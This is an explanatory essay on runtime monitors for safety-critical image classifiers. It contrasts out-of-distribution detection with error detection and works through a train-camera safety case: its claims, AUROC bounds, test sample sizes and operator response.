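The OOD detector was arguably right to flag the construction worker, because he looked unlike the people in the training data. But the flag could also be called a false alarm, because the pedestrian network had recognised him correctly and flagging him discarded a correct answer.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should discard wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. It calls this out-of-model-scope detection, and reports that ranking monitors by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs does not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, partly because doing so avoids having to define "out-of-distribution". It also points out that a trained classifier often gets some of its own training examples wrong.

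For the train camera, the two standards would disagree in half of these cases:

| Input | Classifier's answer | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in daylight | person | accept | accept |
| Passenger at night, if training used only daylight | person | flag | accept |
| Cow | person | flag | flag |
| Passenger in daylight | train | accept | flag |

They agree whenever the input belongs to a new class, as the cow does, but can disagree when an input from a familiar class looks different.

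Li and colleagues extend their own objection, that detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, to models that estimate how probable an input is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

A model trained only on ID data can estimate p(x | ID) but not p(x | OOD). Suppose an image of a hedge and an image of a passenger in an odd hat both have p(x | ID) = 0.001, but p(x | OOD) is 0.01 for the hedge and 0.0001 for the passenger. If one input in 101 is OOD, the odds of being OOD are 1 to 10 for the hedge and 1 to 1,000 for the passenger, yet a density model gives both the same score. Reconstruction error has the same limitation, since an ordinary autoencoder also learns from ID data alone.

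Li and colleagues conclude that for mild changes, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital, it may be better to train a model to handle the changed inputs than to flag them. The two aims can conflict. In their experiments, training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers reduced its accuracy on images with changed conditions by more than 10%.

One reply is that a system needs several monitors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and apply them to a system that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft is within its ODD, for example in suitable weather. The second checks for inputs that lie inside the ODD but are unlike the training data. The third checks the model's internal activity or output for signs that its answer is wrong. According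 to Dario and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommends training data that represent the specified ODD and also stresses the need for OOD monitoring. They add that some failures come from faults that no change in the input would reveal, so all three monitors together would still miss some failures.

Hodge and colleagues agree that a system can handle an unfamiliar input safely, but they argue that the safety case assumes the intended conditions and can't guarantee what happens outside them. On this view, a flag means that the evidence may not apply to this input, which is a good reason for caution even if the classifier's answer is right.

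This is a convincing defence of OOD detection, but not every difference from the training data is worth flagging. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It ought to work under black ceilings too, although its detector may be highly uncertain there. A safety case should therefore report how many OOD inputs the detector catches, how many of the model's errors it catches, and how many correct answers it rejects.

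### A short argument for the train camera

Suppose the builders of a train camera want to use the detector of Orglmeister and colleagues and make four claims: that the model has learned persons and trains, that it flagged a given input because the input is neither, that it will flag unsafe inputs, and that the operator will respond correctly.

Reconstructions contribute most to the claim that the model learned persons and trains. If the decoder redraws unseen passengers and trains recognisably, the latent representation must retain something about them, and unrecognisable reconstructions would count against the claim. But the railway images varied little, so the reconstructions support a narrower claim, that the model learned persons and trains as they usually appeared in that camera's images. The builders would also need accuracy figures from other lines, at night and in rain, with separate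 results for groups such as track workers and children. They would need experiments that alter the image to check whether the classifier uses the features visible in the reconstruction.

The statement **"This input was flagged because it is neither"** contains two claims. To show why the detector flagged the input, the builders need a record of both normalised scores and the threshold. To show that the input is neither a person nor a train, someone has to look at the original image. The word "because" also suggests that flags usually have this cause, which is false if only 2% of flags in service are correct.

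The claim that **"unsafe inputs will be flagged"** is false as worded. An image of a person on the track is the most obvious unsafe input for a train, but an OOD detector should accept it as familiar. The builders should instead claim, separately, that the classifier will recognise people on the track and that the detector will flag unfamiliar obstacles.

Reconstructions do not support the claim about obstacles, because an autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar input well and leave it undetected. The published AUROC of 88.8% is not enough either. Suppose the threshold wrongly flags 5% of ID images, and let t be the share of OOD images caught. Because the curve of correct detections against false alarms never falls, t limits the area under it:

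0.95t ≤ AUROC ≤ 0.95 + 0.05t

With an AUROC of 0.888, t could be anywhere from 0 to 93%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, t would be about 53%. Finding the actual value requires a measurement at the chosen threshold, which Orglmeister and colleagues do not report.

The measurement would also need different images, because nobody selected the 5,001 non-objects to represent dangerous obstacles. A test should include animals, fallen trees and vehicles at various distances and in various conditions. If the detector misses none of n independent test obstacles, the builders can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below m when

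(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 test obstacles without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Either result applies only to obstacles like those tested, so detecting a thousand cows would not show that the detector catches fallen trees.

**"The operator will respond correctly."** This claim is partly about how the reconstruction affects the operator, so the reconstruction can't also be the evidence for it. The studies of human decisions suggest that it might help, do nothing or mislead. The builders need a trial with real operators and need to know what happens if the operator does not respond in time.

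The last two claims form a chain, together with an earlier step that is easy to overlook. If software first picks out likely objects, as it did when the railway dataset was compiled, the detector never examines an obstacle that the software ignores. Let a be the share of unfamiliar obstacles that the software picks out, c the share of those that the detector flags, and r the share of those flags that the operator handles correctly. Then

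share handled correctly = a × c × r

With a = 95%, c = 53% and r = 90%, the result is 45%. An explanation that made operators perfect (r = 100%) would raise it to only 50%. A detector that caught 90% of the obstacles would raise it to 77%, with operators unchanged. The values of a and r are invented, but a builder with measured values could use the same calculation to decide whether to work on the explanation or the detector.

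### Who would use the picture, and when

The same reconstruction can be useful to one person and risky for another, because they have different questions and different amounts of time:

| Person | Time available | Possible use of a reconstruction | Evidence also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weeks or months | To suggest gaps in the training data | Tests on new images of the suspected kind |
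| Assessor before approval | Days or weeks | To question the builders' account of what the model learned | Miss rates, false alarm rates and operator trials |
| Operator | Seconds | None that a trial has yet established | The original camera image and a practised response |
| Accident investigator | Months | To work out what the detector computed and what the operator saw | Recorded scores, threshold and software version |

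A developer loses little by following up a misleading picture, because the next test will show whether the suspicion it raised was right. Hodge and colleagues see the same benefit in generated images of OOD objects, which show people how a detector fails.

An assessor has more reason to be wary, because the builders choose which examples go into the safety case. The assessor would be sensible to ask for reconstructions of randomly chosen inputs, as well as of known misses and false alarms. The builders should explain any picture that contradicts a claim. For SMIRK, an assessor could have asked to see the images of the construction worker that had the highest errors.

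The safety case should not rely on the reconstruction benefiting operators until a trial has shown that it does. If the builders want to display it before then, they have to show that it does not cause harm, such as delaying operators' responses or making a correct flag look like a mistake.

An investigator can reproduce the reconstruction later, since the railway detector uses no random sampling in service and the same image and software should give essentially the same result. With the saved model, the investigator can also edit the obstacle out of the image and check whether the score changes. But if the detector missed the obstacle, it raised no flag, and a system that saves only flagged images would not have kept the image. The builders therefore need to record accepted inputs too, at least for some time before an emergency stop or collision. They should also record what the operator's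 screen displayed, because a blurred human figure may have led the operator to the wrong decision even if it played no part in the detector's.
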